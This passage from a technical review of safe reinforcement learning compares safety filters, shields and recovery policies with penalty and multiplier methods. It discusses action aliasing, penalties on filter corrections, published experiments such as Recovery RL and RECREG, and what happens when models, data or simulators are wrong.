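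where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The left side is the best that the agent can do with the filter, and the right side is the best that it could do by choosing only safe actions. They are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. It never executes anything else, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Since the two problems have the same update rule, and this rule has only one solution when $\gamma<1$, they also have the same optimal values.

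Suppose that in some state gentle braking is worth 7, full braking is worth 4, and keeping the same speed is unsafe. A perfect filter might replace keeping the same speed with full braking. The three proposals would then be worth 7, 4 and 4, and gentle braking would still be the best. A filter that also replaced gentle braking with full braking would leave the agent with 4.

By the same reasoning, an agent with an overcautious filter can still learn the best policy that the filter permits. It loses only the difference in performance between that policy and the best safe policy. Excessive caution is therefore a flaw in a particular filter rather than in filtering generally.

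The theorem also requires that each run start in the safe set, that rewards be bounded, that the environment and the filter not change over time, and that the filter stay in place after training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter, as long as it still explores enough, but the theorem does not specify how long this takes. A perfect filter is also hard to obtain because, according to Oh and colleagues, computing the exact largest safe set is practical only up to about six continuous state variables.

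### Tests with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks that give the agent 40 and 72 sensor readings, far too many for an exact computation. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and an estimate of each state's safety over 2 million steps in a simulator. Their value-based filter used that estimate. Their rollout-based filter simulated the agent's proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could safely slow almost to a stop.

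In the first task, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the second, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a wall. The researchers trained each agent five times. The rollout-based filter allowed no violations on either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its estimates were inexact, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

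The experiments compared the filtered agents with CPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm also used to train the filtered agents. A violation ended the unfiltered SAC agent's episode, which discouraged violations without an explicit penalty. On the goal task, SAC earned about the same reward with and without a filter. CPO earned much less in the 100,000 training steps available but caught up with longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, even compared with CPO after longer training. This is probably because an unfiltered agent often hits the wall when driving fast on the circle, while the filtered agent collects more useful experience.

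These results are consistent with the theorem, but the comparison favors the filter. Training its fallback policy took 13 to 20 times as many steps as training the agents on the tasks, and the violation counts exclude any violations during that earlier training. A designer could reuse the filter for other tasks with the same robot and hazards without repeating this training. The baselines also limit the evidence, because CPO was the only constrained algorithm among them and no agent received an explicit penalty for violations.

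### Action aliasing

Even if the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe policy, the agent may have trouble finding it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study one cause, which they call *action aliasing*. Suppose actions up to 1 are safe, and the filter executes the safe action closest to the one proposed. Whether the agent proposes 1.5 or 5, the filter executes 1. The next state and the reward are the same, so the agent can't learn that 1.5 was closer to being safe.

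This matters most when the best action is well inside the limit. Suppose the value of an executed action is $-(a-0.6)^2$, so 0.6 is best, and the filter replaces any proposal above 1 with 1. Without the filter, a proposal of 5 has a value of −19.4, and following the slope at that point leads the agent to propose less. With the filter, every proposal above 1 has a value of −0.16, so the slope is zero, and an agent that improves its policy by following the slope may keep proposing 5. The system stays safe, but the agent does not discover that 0.6 is better.

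If an action has several components, projection usually prevents the agent from seeing the effects only of changes at right angles to the limit. The agent can still learn which way to move along the limit. At a corner where several limits meet, projection can prevent it from seeing the effects of changes in more directions.

The effect also depends on how the learning algorithm treats the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm estimates the value of each proposal and needs no modification. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm estimates only the values of executed actions. It then calculates how much a small change in the proposal would change the executed action, which in the example is zero for every proposal above 1.

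Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, so the choice matters only for learning. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, even the updates are identical. For deterministic policies, aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, because the slope is then exactly zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the slope is zero only if the value estimates are perfect. A neural network's errors can leave a small slope, which may be enough for the policy to start changing again.

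Their experiments mostly support this analysis. With TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment gave a better return than treating it as part of the policy on three of four tasks. On a quadrotor task, for example, the average return was −49 with the filter in the environment and −66 with the filter in the policy. On the fourth task, balancing a pendulum, treating the filter as part of the policy gave a slightly better return.

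### How a penalty on corrections restores the signal

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r'(s,a)=r\big(s,F(s,a)\big)-w\,\lVert a-F(s,a)\rVert^2$$

where $w$ is a weight. With $w=0.5$, a proposal of 5 now costs 8 and a proposal of 1.5 costs 0.125. The agent can tell them apart again, and the slope leads it towards 1. Once exploration takes its proposals below 1, the penalty disappears and the ordinary values lead it to 0.6.

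A penalty for failure must exceed a threshold to make the best policy safe. The penalty for corrected actions has no such threshold, because the filter already prevents failures. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter corrects. With a perfect filter, the penalty therefore leaves the best safe policy's return unchanged and can only lower the returns of other policies.

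The weight still has a large effect on learning. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights from 0.1 to 2 on each task, using TD3 and A2C, whose policy samples actions from a probability distribution. The table gives average returns with the filter as part of the environment. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Task | Algorithm | No penalty | Best weight | Worst weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
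| Pendulum | TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum | A2C | −177.1 | −24.6 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor | TD3 | −49.4 | −42.8 | −49.8 |
| Quadrotor | A2C | −66.1 | −50.3 | −52.8 |
| Navigation | TD3 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −48.1 |
| Navigation | A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −56.1 |
| Building energy management | TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −23.1 |
| Building energy management | A2C | −14.1 | −13.4 | −14.1 |

The penalty helped A2C greatly on the pendulum, where the average number of corrections per run fell from 170 to 0.5 at the best weight. It also helped both algorithms on the quadrotor. But in three of the eight cases, every weight lowered the average return, and some of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

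The navigation task was especially difficult because an obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal. The best safe actions were therefore usually at the safety limit, and it was hard to balance the penalty against progress towards the goal. With A2C and a penalty weight of 1 or 2, the filter made 100 corrections per run, up from 57 without a penalty.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not remove the zero slope. Markgraf and colleagues trained a second network to predict future corrections and used its predictions to adjust the agent's proposals directly. They also tested a simpler version that penalised only the current correction. With TD3 and the best weights, at least one of the two always matched or beat the penalised agent with the filter in the environment. On the energy task, for instance, the second network raised the return to −12.6. Putting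 the filter in the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

The way a filter corrects actions also affects learning. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms or variants and trained each agent ten times. Every filtered agent was safe throughout, while the unfiltered agents still had some violations after training converged.

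On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action gave the highest average reward of the three methods, and the filter intervened less often than with projection. One explanation is that projection always chooses an action at the edge of the safe range. This often leads to a state with few safe actions, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. Random replacement also makes the agent try actions from the whole safe range. Masking gave mixed results on the quadrotor, where its box-shaped ranges fitted the safe actions poorly.

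Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. The average reward also exceeded that of the unfiltered agents. A constant penalty was enough on these tasks, so the penalty did not need to depend on the size of the correction.

They also tested whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one the filter executed. Learning from the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The harm was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its training data come from its current policy. That policy might almost never choose the replacement action.

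Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions and adding a penalty as a simple starting point. But both of their tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting state in the middle of the safe set, so safety and reward hardly conflict. Markgraf and colleagues' navigation results give reason to doubt that the same benefit would appear when the best route runs close to a hazard.

### Blending actions instead of overriding them

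Cao and colleagues avoid most sudden overrides by mixing the agent's action with that of a backup policy. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{agent}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not a Lagrange multiplier. It depends on a safety margin $m$ that is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge:

$$\lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

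The agent learns $p$, which determines how late the backup gains influence. At a margin of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.38 if $p=1$ but only 0.12 if $p=4$. At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup takes over completely.

Blending keeps different proposals distinct. If the backup's action is 0 and $\lambda=0.5$, proposals of 0.8 and 1.6 become 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent can still learn which is better. The random variation in its actions also shrinks as it approaches the edge. But AutoSafe changes some actions that were already safe, so the theorem about perfect filters does not apply.

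The table compares AutoSafe with SimplexRL, which switches abruptly to a backup policy. Each cell gives the return and the number of violations, averaged over five training runs.

| Simulated task | Abrupt switching | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 384.5; 0 | 477.7; 0 |
| Regulate blood glucose | −124.0; 0 | −131.2; 0 |
| Fly a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5; 50 | 740.8; 0 |
| Navigate with a four-legged robot | 1,880.5; 0.2 | 2,015.2; 0 |

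Blending made the largest difference on the quadrotor. Abrupt switching was slightly better for glucose, and the difference on the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs. The 50 violations on the quadrotor suggest that the safety design behind the switch did not fully work there. AutoSafe builds on the same kind of design, so its lack of violations in experiments does not prove that it can never fail.

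Another experiment tested the claim about lost information more directly. The backup always steered the cart to the centre of the track, while the agent had to balance the pole with the cart at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it. With abrupt switching and an off-centre target, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the errors in the agent's value estimates rose sharply. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the backup for all three targets. It also learned a higher $p$, which delayed the backup's influence, when the target was further from the centre. In three training runs on a real cart-pole, AutoSafe stayed safe while its performance improved.

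### What a filter and a penalty achieve together

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined a predictive filter with a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction, and started every training run from a state that the filter could keep safe. Their simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the agent always had an incentive to leave that area. They compared agents trained this way with agents trained without a filter, some of which received a fixed penalty for each violation. All the agents used the filter in the final test.

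The best combined agent earned 214, the best agent with a violation penalty earned 210, and the agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty earned 200. During training, the combined agent was outside the limits in 0.22 per cent of steps, compared with 67 per cent for the agent with the violation penalty. The combined agent's violations occurred because the researchers had relaxed the filter's limits slightly so that it could always find a solution. The combined agents also needed fewer steps to learn, but each step took about five times as long to compute because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem.

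The researchers then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and tested them on a real Crazyflie drone, with five flights per policy. The best agent trained with both a filter and a penalty earned an average of 316 out of a possible 375, 20 per cent more than the 264 earned by the agent trained with neither. But an agent trained with only a violation penalty earned 312 and flew more smoothly, so a penalty alone could account for most of the improvement. Adding the filter to training again mainly reduced violations, which fell from 14 to 6 per cent of steps in the simulator.

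A filter also lets the agent learn from a penalty before anything goes wrong, because the penalty can apply when the filter corrects an action rather than only after a failure. If the designer gives this penalty too little weight, the agent may rely heavily on the filter, but the filter still blocks its unsafe actions.

The weight also affects how well the agent performs if the filter is removed after training. In the first simulator, an agent with a correction weight of 0.1 earned 213 with the filter and only 11 without it. With a weight of 10, the agent earned 211 either way. The penalty therefore made the agent's performance less dependent on the filter, but every policy still broke the limits when it flew without the filter.

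## Which family causes fewer failures on the same tasks?

On most tasks where researchers have compared the two families, agents with a filter or a recovery policy failed less often than agents with a penalty or a multiplier. The published counts overstate this advantage because they usually omit failures from gathering data for the filter and training it. On several other tasks, a penalty or a multiplier did as well or better.

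### Recovery RL: learning from recorded violations

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison in *Recovery RL*. Their agent has a task policy, which pursues reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which takes over when the task policy's action looks too risky. They supply recorded violations instead of assuming a model of the system. For the navigation tasks, they produced these violations by placing the agent at various points and steering it into the nearest obstacle.

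From these records, the algorithm learns a *risk estimate*, the discounted probability of a future violation. Since a violation ends the episode, the estimate is 1 in a violating state and otherwise follows

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\approx\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is the next action of the combined agent. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the recovery policy acts instead. The algorithm trains the recovery policy to make the risk estimate as low as possible.

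Whether a possible failure exceeds the threshold depends on both how likely it is and how soon it would happen. On one navigation task, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of $0.8^5=0.33$ and triggers the recovery policy, but one that is certain to happen in six steps has a risk of 0.26 and does not. A 40 per cent chance of a collision on the next step has a risk of 0.32, which also triggers the policy.

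When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm stores the outcome with the action the task policy proposed rather than the one the robot executed. The task policy can then learn what its own proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

### How Recovery RL compared with penalties and multipliers

The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five other safe methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. One method subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation. Two adjusted a multiplier during training, and another started with a large weight on risk and lowered it to zero. The fifth, SQRL, combined a multiplier with a filter that redraws actions until one has a low enough risk.

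All the methods used the same learning algorithm, SAC, and all except the fixed penalty used the same records and risk estimate. The experiment therefore mainly compares ways of using a risk estimate. Recovery RL had a small advantage in tuning because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and the threshold to suit it, then reused them for the other methods, though they also tuned the other methods' weights on each task.

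The Recovery RL paper scored each method by (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), counted over all of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but broke the constraint much more often. On two tasks where a gripper had to pull out a block without toppling others, Recovery RL needed a recovery policy that planned with a learned model, and a simpler one did much worse.

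The score is hard to interpret when violations are rare. An agent with 500 successes scores 501 with no violations and 250.5 with one. Agents with similar scores can also differ in safety. An agent with 200 successes and nine violations scores 20.1, while an agent with 40 successes and one violation scores 20.5. In the raw violation counts, Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task but not always the safest. When a moving arm crossed the gripper's workspace, Recovery RL also completed fewer tasks than the most successful other method.

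Thananjeyan and colleagues then used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. Using only camera images, the robot had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method, but they compared it only with an ordinary multiplier method and an unconstrained agent, with three runs each.

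The violations had different causes in simulation and on the robot. On the simulated block task without the moving arm, at least 95 per cent happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the risk estimate had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed or started too late. On the robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the risk estimate had not detected the danger.

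### One safety test, enforced in two ways

A cleaner comparison keeps the safety test the same and changes only what happens when an action fails it. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, did this with agents that choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save communication, so the reward favours them. Before each action, the program predicts the system's angle $q$ at the next update, $\tau$ seconds later:

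$$\hat q=q+\tau\,\dot q+\tfrac12\tau^2\,\ddot q$$

Here $\dot q$ is the angular speed and $\ddot q$ is the acceleration given by a simplified model. In the override version, a backup controller takes over at the shortest interval if the prediction exceeds a limit. The penalty version still executes the agent's action but subtracts a cost, weighted by a multiplier with a budget of 1 per cent of steps.

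The table gives averages over three training runs, with 100 test episodes each. "Best" refers to the saved policy with the highest reward per step.

| System | Interval with override, best (s) | Interval with penalty, best (s) | Steps over the limit with penalty, best | Steps over the limit with penalty, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.304 | 8.0% | 43% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 | 0.149 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
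| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.188 | 35% | 59% |

The agents achieved longer intervals with the override on all three systems, and Haroon and colleagues list these agents' violations as zero "by construction". The override version also subtracted 100 from the reward for each intervention, so it combined a filter with a penalty.

The percentages measure the share of steps over the limit, not how often episodes end in a crash. The quadrotor's limit is 9.6 degrees, but an episode ends only at 30 degrees, so the quadrotor can exceed the limit without ending the episode. The cart-pole's limit and failure angle are both 12 degrees, so an episode can contain at most one violating step. Many episodes with the final penalty version ended early, although only 0.3 per cent of steps were over the limit.

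The claim of safety by construction is also too strong, because the filter checks only the next state. Suppose the pendulum starts 5.7 degrees left of upright, moving right at 29 degrees per second, which is within the permitted starting range. The agent pushes right with full torque for 0.2 seconds. The filter predicts an angle of 5.2 degrees and accepts the action, since the limit is 8.6. According to the paper's equations, the pendulum actually reaches 6.0 degrees, moving at 95 degrees per second. The motor is too weak to stop it from there, so it will fall whatever the backup controller does.

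Haroon and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their stability proof does not directly imply that the angle stays within the limit. The trained agents evidently kept it there, since their test episodes ran to the end. This is good evidence that these agents respect the limit, but it does not guarantee that every agent using the filter will.

The penalty did much better on a quadrotor that could move in three dimensions. This experiment used SAC instead of deep Q-learning, the algorithm behind the table. Neither version had any violations, and the penalty version held its actions slightly longer, for 0.312 seconds against 0.302. An agent with no filter at all reached 0.310. Each version was trained only once, and the system was different, but the result suggests that some of the penalty's failures came from the learning algorithm rather than from soft enforcement.

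### RECREG: a different risk estimate

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also trains a task policy and a backup policy, but changes the risk estimate. Recovery RL estimates the risk of the combined agent, so an unsafe task policy can make a harmless action look dangerous. RECREG estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. It assigns rejected actions a value of zero, which steers the task policy away from them.

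The designer sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on the total probability of failure and divides it among the steps. If the backup is safe enough from every starting state and the risk estimates are correct, the whole run fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For a limit of 5 per cent divided equally over 400 steps, each action may carry a risk of at most 0.0125 per cent.

This guarantee holds from the first episode if the transition probabilities are known. If the algorithm has to learn them by counting outcomes in a 20-by-20 grid with lava, the formula in the proof requires on the order of 400 billion tries of every action in every state, including steps into the lava. This figure leaves out a further logarithmic factor.

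Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on nine small tasks, with ten runs per method. The table shows five of these tasks. Each cell gives the return and the share of safe episodes among the last 100. The RECREG results are for the version that learns without a model.

| Task and required safety | RECREG | Fixed penalty | PPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a data buffer from emptying, 96% | −21.7; 96.1% | −22.3; 97.5% | −25.0; 99.0% | −23.2; 95.7% |
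| Cross a bridge over lava, 95% | 1.00; 99.8% | 1.00; 99.8% | 0.00; 95.9% | 0.00; 98.2% |
| Small coloured grid, 95% | 0.91; 99.6% | 1.00; 99.8% | 1.00; 97.4% | 1.00; 96.9% |
| Large coloured grid with a timed rule, 99% | 26.5; 97.9% | 22.4; 94.7% | 19.1; 96.8% | 11.3; 97.4% |
| Mini Pacman, 99% | 0.91; 89.4% | 0.93; 88.3% | 0.98; 89.1% | 0.49; 97.3% |

The fixed penalty is the most informative comparison for RECREG because both build on Q-learning. It matched RECREG on the bridge and beat it on the small grid, even though the penalty was the same, 10, on eight of the nine tasks. RECREG was clearly better on the large grid, where the agent had to reach a particular place within ten steps of touching certain squares. It is unclear whether RECREG met the safety requirement there, because the paper gives it as 99 per cent in one place and 97.5 per cent in another.

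In Mini Pacman, where a ghost chases the agent, none of the methods in the table was safe in at least 99 per cent of episodes. A version of RECREG that learned a model was safe in 98.4 per cent but earned a reward of only 0.06. When RECREG was given the true transition probabilities, which its rivals did not have, it was safe in 99.7 per cent of episodes and earned a reward of 0.995.

The researchers also tested a neural-network version of RECREG on tasks with images. They compared it with an augmented Lagrangian built on the same learning algorithm, with five runs per method. On three Safety Gym tasks, RECREG had 5, 21 and 4 violations per 1,000 steps, against 11, 34 and 44 for the augmented Lagrangian. RECREG's reward was lower on all three, for example 7.9 against 12.7 on the second.

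In the video game Seaquest, the result depended on the safety rule. One rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, keep enough oxygen and avoid being hit. RECREG broke this rule less than half as often as the augmented Lagrangian and earned more than four times as much reward. The other rule gave the submarine 30 steps to surface after picking up a diver. The augmented Lagrangian broke this one less often, 1.9 times per 10,000 steps against 2.5, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the results. It earned only about a fifth as much reward as RECREG.

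### What the counts leave out

These studies count failures over different periods and give the competing methods different resources.

| Comparison | Runs per method | Result | Omission or difference that affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, six simulated tasks | 10 | Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best rival | Count omits 363 to 3,466 recorded violating states per task |
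| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical robot | 3 | Recovery RL scored 3 times as high | Count omits 649 recorded violating states |
| Haroon and colleagues, three systems | 3 | Override had longer intervals; penalty exceeded the limit in 0 to 35% of steps at its best | Only the override version had a backup controller |
| Haroon and colleagues, 3D quadrotor | 1 | No violations with either version | Only the override version had a backup controller |
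| Goodall and Belardinelli, nine small tasks | 10 | Mixed | Safety figures cover only the last 100 episodes |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Safety Gym | 5 | RECREG had fewer violations but lower returns | Methods had different safety targets |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Seaquest | 5 | RECREG had fewer violations under one rule, slightly more under the other | Methods had different safety targets |

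The multipliers used the same recorded data as the method in *Recovery RL*, so the violations in that data do not bias the comparison between them. Those violations matter in the comparison with the fixed penalty, which used no recorded data, and to anyone paying for the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that such collisions are less harmful than uncontrolled ones because people can supervise them. A designer may also need far fewer of them. On the block task, Recovery RL worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the 20,000 used in the main experiment. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained about 18 violating states. Recovery RL did much worse with no recorded data.

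A failure count can also omit failures that occur while the filter is being trained, as it did in the study by Oh and colleagues. If the filter is used for only one task, those failures may outnumber the ones it prevents.

Only some of the experiments measure safety while the agent is learning. Recovery RL's score covers all of training, whereas Haroon and colleagues tested saved policies. SOOPER's advantage over its rivals is stronger evidence about safety during learning, because it held throughout training and every method started from the same policy. Sharing that policy also removes much of the unfairness of giving only the filtered agent a safe controller.

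Low failure counts can also come from agents that have not learned the task. PPO with a multiplier and CPO earned no reward on the bridge, so their safety there is little evidence of how they would cross it. The same is true of the inactive agents in HASARD. The safe reward that Wagner and colleagues used to test SB-TRPO avoids this problem. Longer training can also change the ranking. It helped CPO in Oh and colleagues' tests, but Haroon and colleagues' penalty version was less safe at the end of training than at its best.

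Many of the test tasks also make rescue easy. In two of Recovery RL's navigation tasks, the agent sets its velocity directly and can turn away from a wall almost immediately. Haroon and colleagues limit their method to keeping a system near a known resting state, for which engineers can design a backup controller in advance. In the lava grids, the agent can stay where it is, apart from an occasional slip.

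Mini Pacman has no such safe place, and the model-free version of RECREG was about as unsafe there as the fixed penalty. Recovery RL had similar trouble with the moving arm. With the planning recovery policy, 73 per cent of the violations on that task happened before the recovery policy had taken over. The evidence for filters is therefore strongest where the system has somewhere safe to wait, and much weaker where the hazard can move towards the agent.

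## What happens when the model, data or cost signal is wrong?

Both families rely on assumptions that may be false. A filter can use a wrong model, an agent can meet conditions that its data or simulator did not include, and a cost signal can omit an event that matters. Designers can allow for a model error if they know how large it can be, but the system must then act more cautiously. Neither a penalty nor a filter protects against a hazard that nobody specified.

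### A filter that overestimates the brakes

In the earlier example, the car was 10 metres from the wall at 8 metres per second, and the filter accepted gentle braking at 0.44 metres per second squared for the next half second, based on a maximum braking rate of 5. Suppose the road is wet and the tyres allow only 4. The car still brakes gently, and half a second later it is 6.05 metres from the wall, moving at 7.78 metres per second. It could just stop in that distance on a dry road, but it needs 7.57 metres on the wet one, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 3.5 metres per second.

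The filter predicted the next state correctly, but the safe set wrongly included a state from which the real car could not stop. The induction argument fails at that state because it requires a safe action in every state of the set.

A filter that assumed brakes of 4 would have required braking at 1.88 in that half second, and the car would have stopped in time. But that filter would be too cautious on dry days.

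### Models that cover everything the system does

A hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system might do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model *conformant*. Ordinary models are not conformant because engineers fit them to minimise the average error. For example, if a model predicts stopping distance correctly on average and its errors are symmetric, the predicted distance is too short for half of all stops.

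Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start from an ordinary model and add sets of possible disturbances. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest sets that let the model reproduce every recorded run. If there are $n$ recordings and the program adjusts $d$ set sizes, the average chance that the model also covers a new run is at least

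$$1-\frac{d}{n+1}$$

For an industrial robot arm with seven adjustable sizes and 200 recordings, this is 96.5 per cent. In tests, the model reproduced 98 per cent of new recordings on average, but each recording lasted only half a second. If successive half-seconds were independent, the arm would stay within the model for a whole minute only 9 per cent of the time. Once the arm leaves the model, a proof based on the model no longer applies, though an accident does not necessarily follow.

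The formula also requires the new runs to come from the same distribution as the recordings, so a thousand recordings from dry roads do not make it valid on wet ones. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) similarly notes that engineers can check conformance on a finite set of measurements but cannot prove it in general. A hard guarantee for a physical machine therefore always depends on a judgement about which conditions the machine will meet.

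### Adding a margin to the barrier condition

Robust control barrier functions allow for errors in the model's predictions. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a condition that, in the notation of the car example, becomes

$$m(\hat s_{t+1})-c\ge(1-\kappa)\,m(s_t)$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $c$ is an extra margin. If the real safety margin never falls short of the predicted one by more than $c$, the real system meets the original condition. Suppose a gust of wind can reduce the car's margin by 0.3 metres in one step. With $\kappa=1$, the smallest acceptable braking then rises from 0.44 to 0.77.

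This would not have saved the car on the wet road. The one-step prediction was exact there, so a designer who set $c$ from prediction errors would have set it to zero. The designer also has to calculate the safe set assuming the weakest brakes the car might have.

Choosing $c$ is difficult in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) represents the disturbance as a set, which it estimates from data. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) argues that such filters are very cautious until they have a lot of data, which hinders exploration when the agent most needs it. It instead uses a disturbance observer, which estimates the current disturbance from the system's motion without learning a model. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, this method had a lower violation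 rate than one that learned the error with a Gaussian process.

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, combined an observer with a learned correction to the model and tested the combination on a small physical racing car. An observer still cannot detect a limit that the system has not yet reached. For example, a car responds to gentle braking in the same way on wet and dry roads, so the observer cannot detect the lower grip until the car needs to brake hard.

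*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn a barrier function without an explicit formula for the system's dynamics. The method uses reinforcement learning against an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance. The designer still has to state how large the disturbances can be.

### Robust shielding

When outcomes are random, building a shield normally requires the probability of each one. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield without knowing these probabilities. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and calculate an interval for the probability of each outcome. They then compute the shield using the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

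Suppose a robot has taken an action 100 times without slipping into lava. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 3.6 per cent. After 1,000 tries without a slip, it extends to only 0.37 per cent. If the designer permits a total risk of 1 per cent, the shield must block the action in the first case and may allow it in the second. The published method is more cautious, because it requires 95 per cent confidence that all its intervals are correct simultaneously.

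During a run, the shield tracks how much of the permitted risk remains. It lets the agent act only if the future risk, averaged over the worst-case outcomes, is no greater than that amount. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the safety requirement if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under some further conditions, the shield also allows a policy whose return is no lower than that of the best policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals.

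The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman. A shield built from simple estimates often missed the required level of safety with few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shield met that level, and its reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities as the samples increased to 20,000 for each action in each state. With very few samples, however, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

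The measured safety levels are rough, since each came from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs. The theorem is stronger evidence, but it applies only to the system that supplied the samples. If the simulator is wrong, the shield's intervals narrow around the wrong probabilities. Sampling can't prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must either know which outcomes can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that can.

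### When the data no longer match the system

*Distribution shift* means that an agent faces different conditions from those that produced its data. A change in the weather can cause it. Learning can also cause it, because a new policy takes different actions and reaches different states.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter whose model is approximately linear in the state and extra quantities computed from it. They set the filter's margin to cover 95 per cent of the model's errors on data from one policy. On the policies that agents later learned for quadrotor tasks, the same margin covered as little as 3 per cent of the errors.

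The cause was a lack of variety in the data. The policy that collected them added very little random noise to its actions, so about 97 per cent of the variation in the actions depended on the state. The fitting program could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy usually took it. For one of the quadrotor's four motors, it got the direction of the effect wrong. Adding more noise during data collection raised the median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88 and 96 per cent. Keeping the poor model and recalculating the margin also restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times as large, and some then used up most of what the motors could do.

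Kushwaha and Biron also propose testing the finished policy and filter together. If at most 8 of 300 fresh episodes are unsafe, the designer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per episode is no more than 5 per cent. This conclusion needs no assumption about the model, but it applies only to that policy under the test conditions. It does not apply to training, because every update produces a new policy.

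### From the simulator to the real machine

Objective-based methods don't require a model, but designers often train the agent in a simulator to avoid real accidents. Errors in the simulator then affect the cost that the agent learns from. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as mass and motor strength. The agent has to meet its cost budget only on average across these versions, so it can still exceed the budget on the real machine.

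As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derived a limit on the difference. If $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost in simulation and $C_{\text{real}}$ the cost on the machine, then

$$C_{\text{real}}\le C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, and $L$ limits how quickly the expected future cost changes between states. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=1$ and $\bar D=0.05$, the second term is 4.95. To stay within a budget of 25 on the real machine, the agent should aim for about 20 in the simulator.

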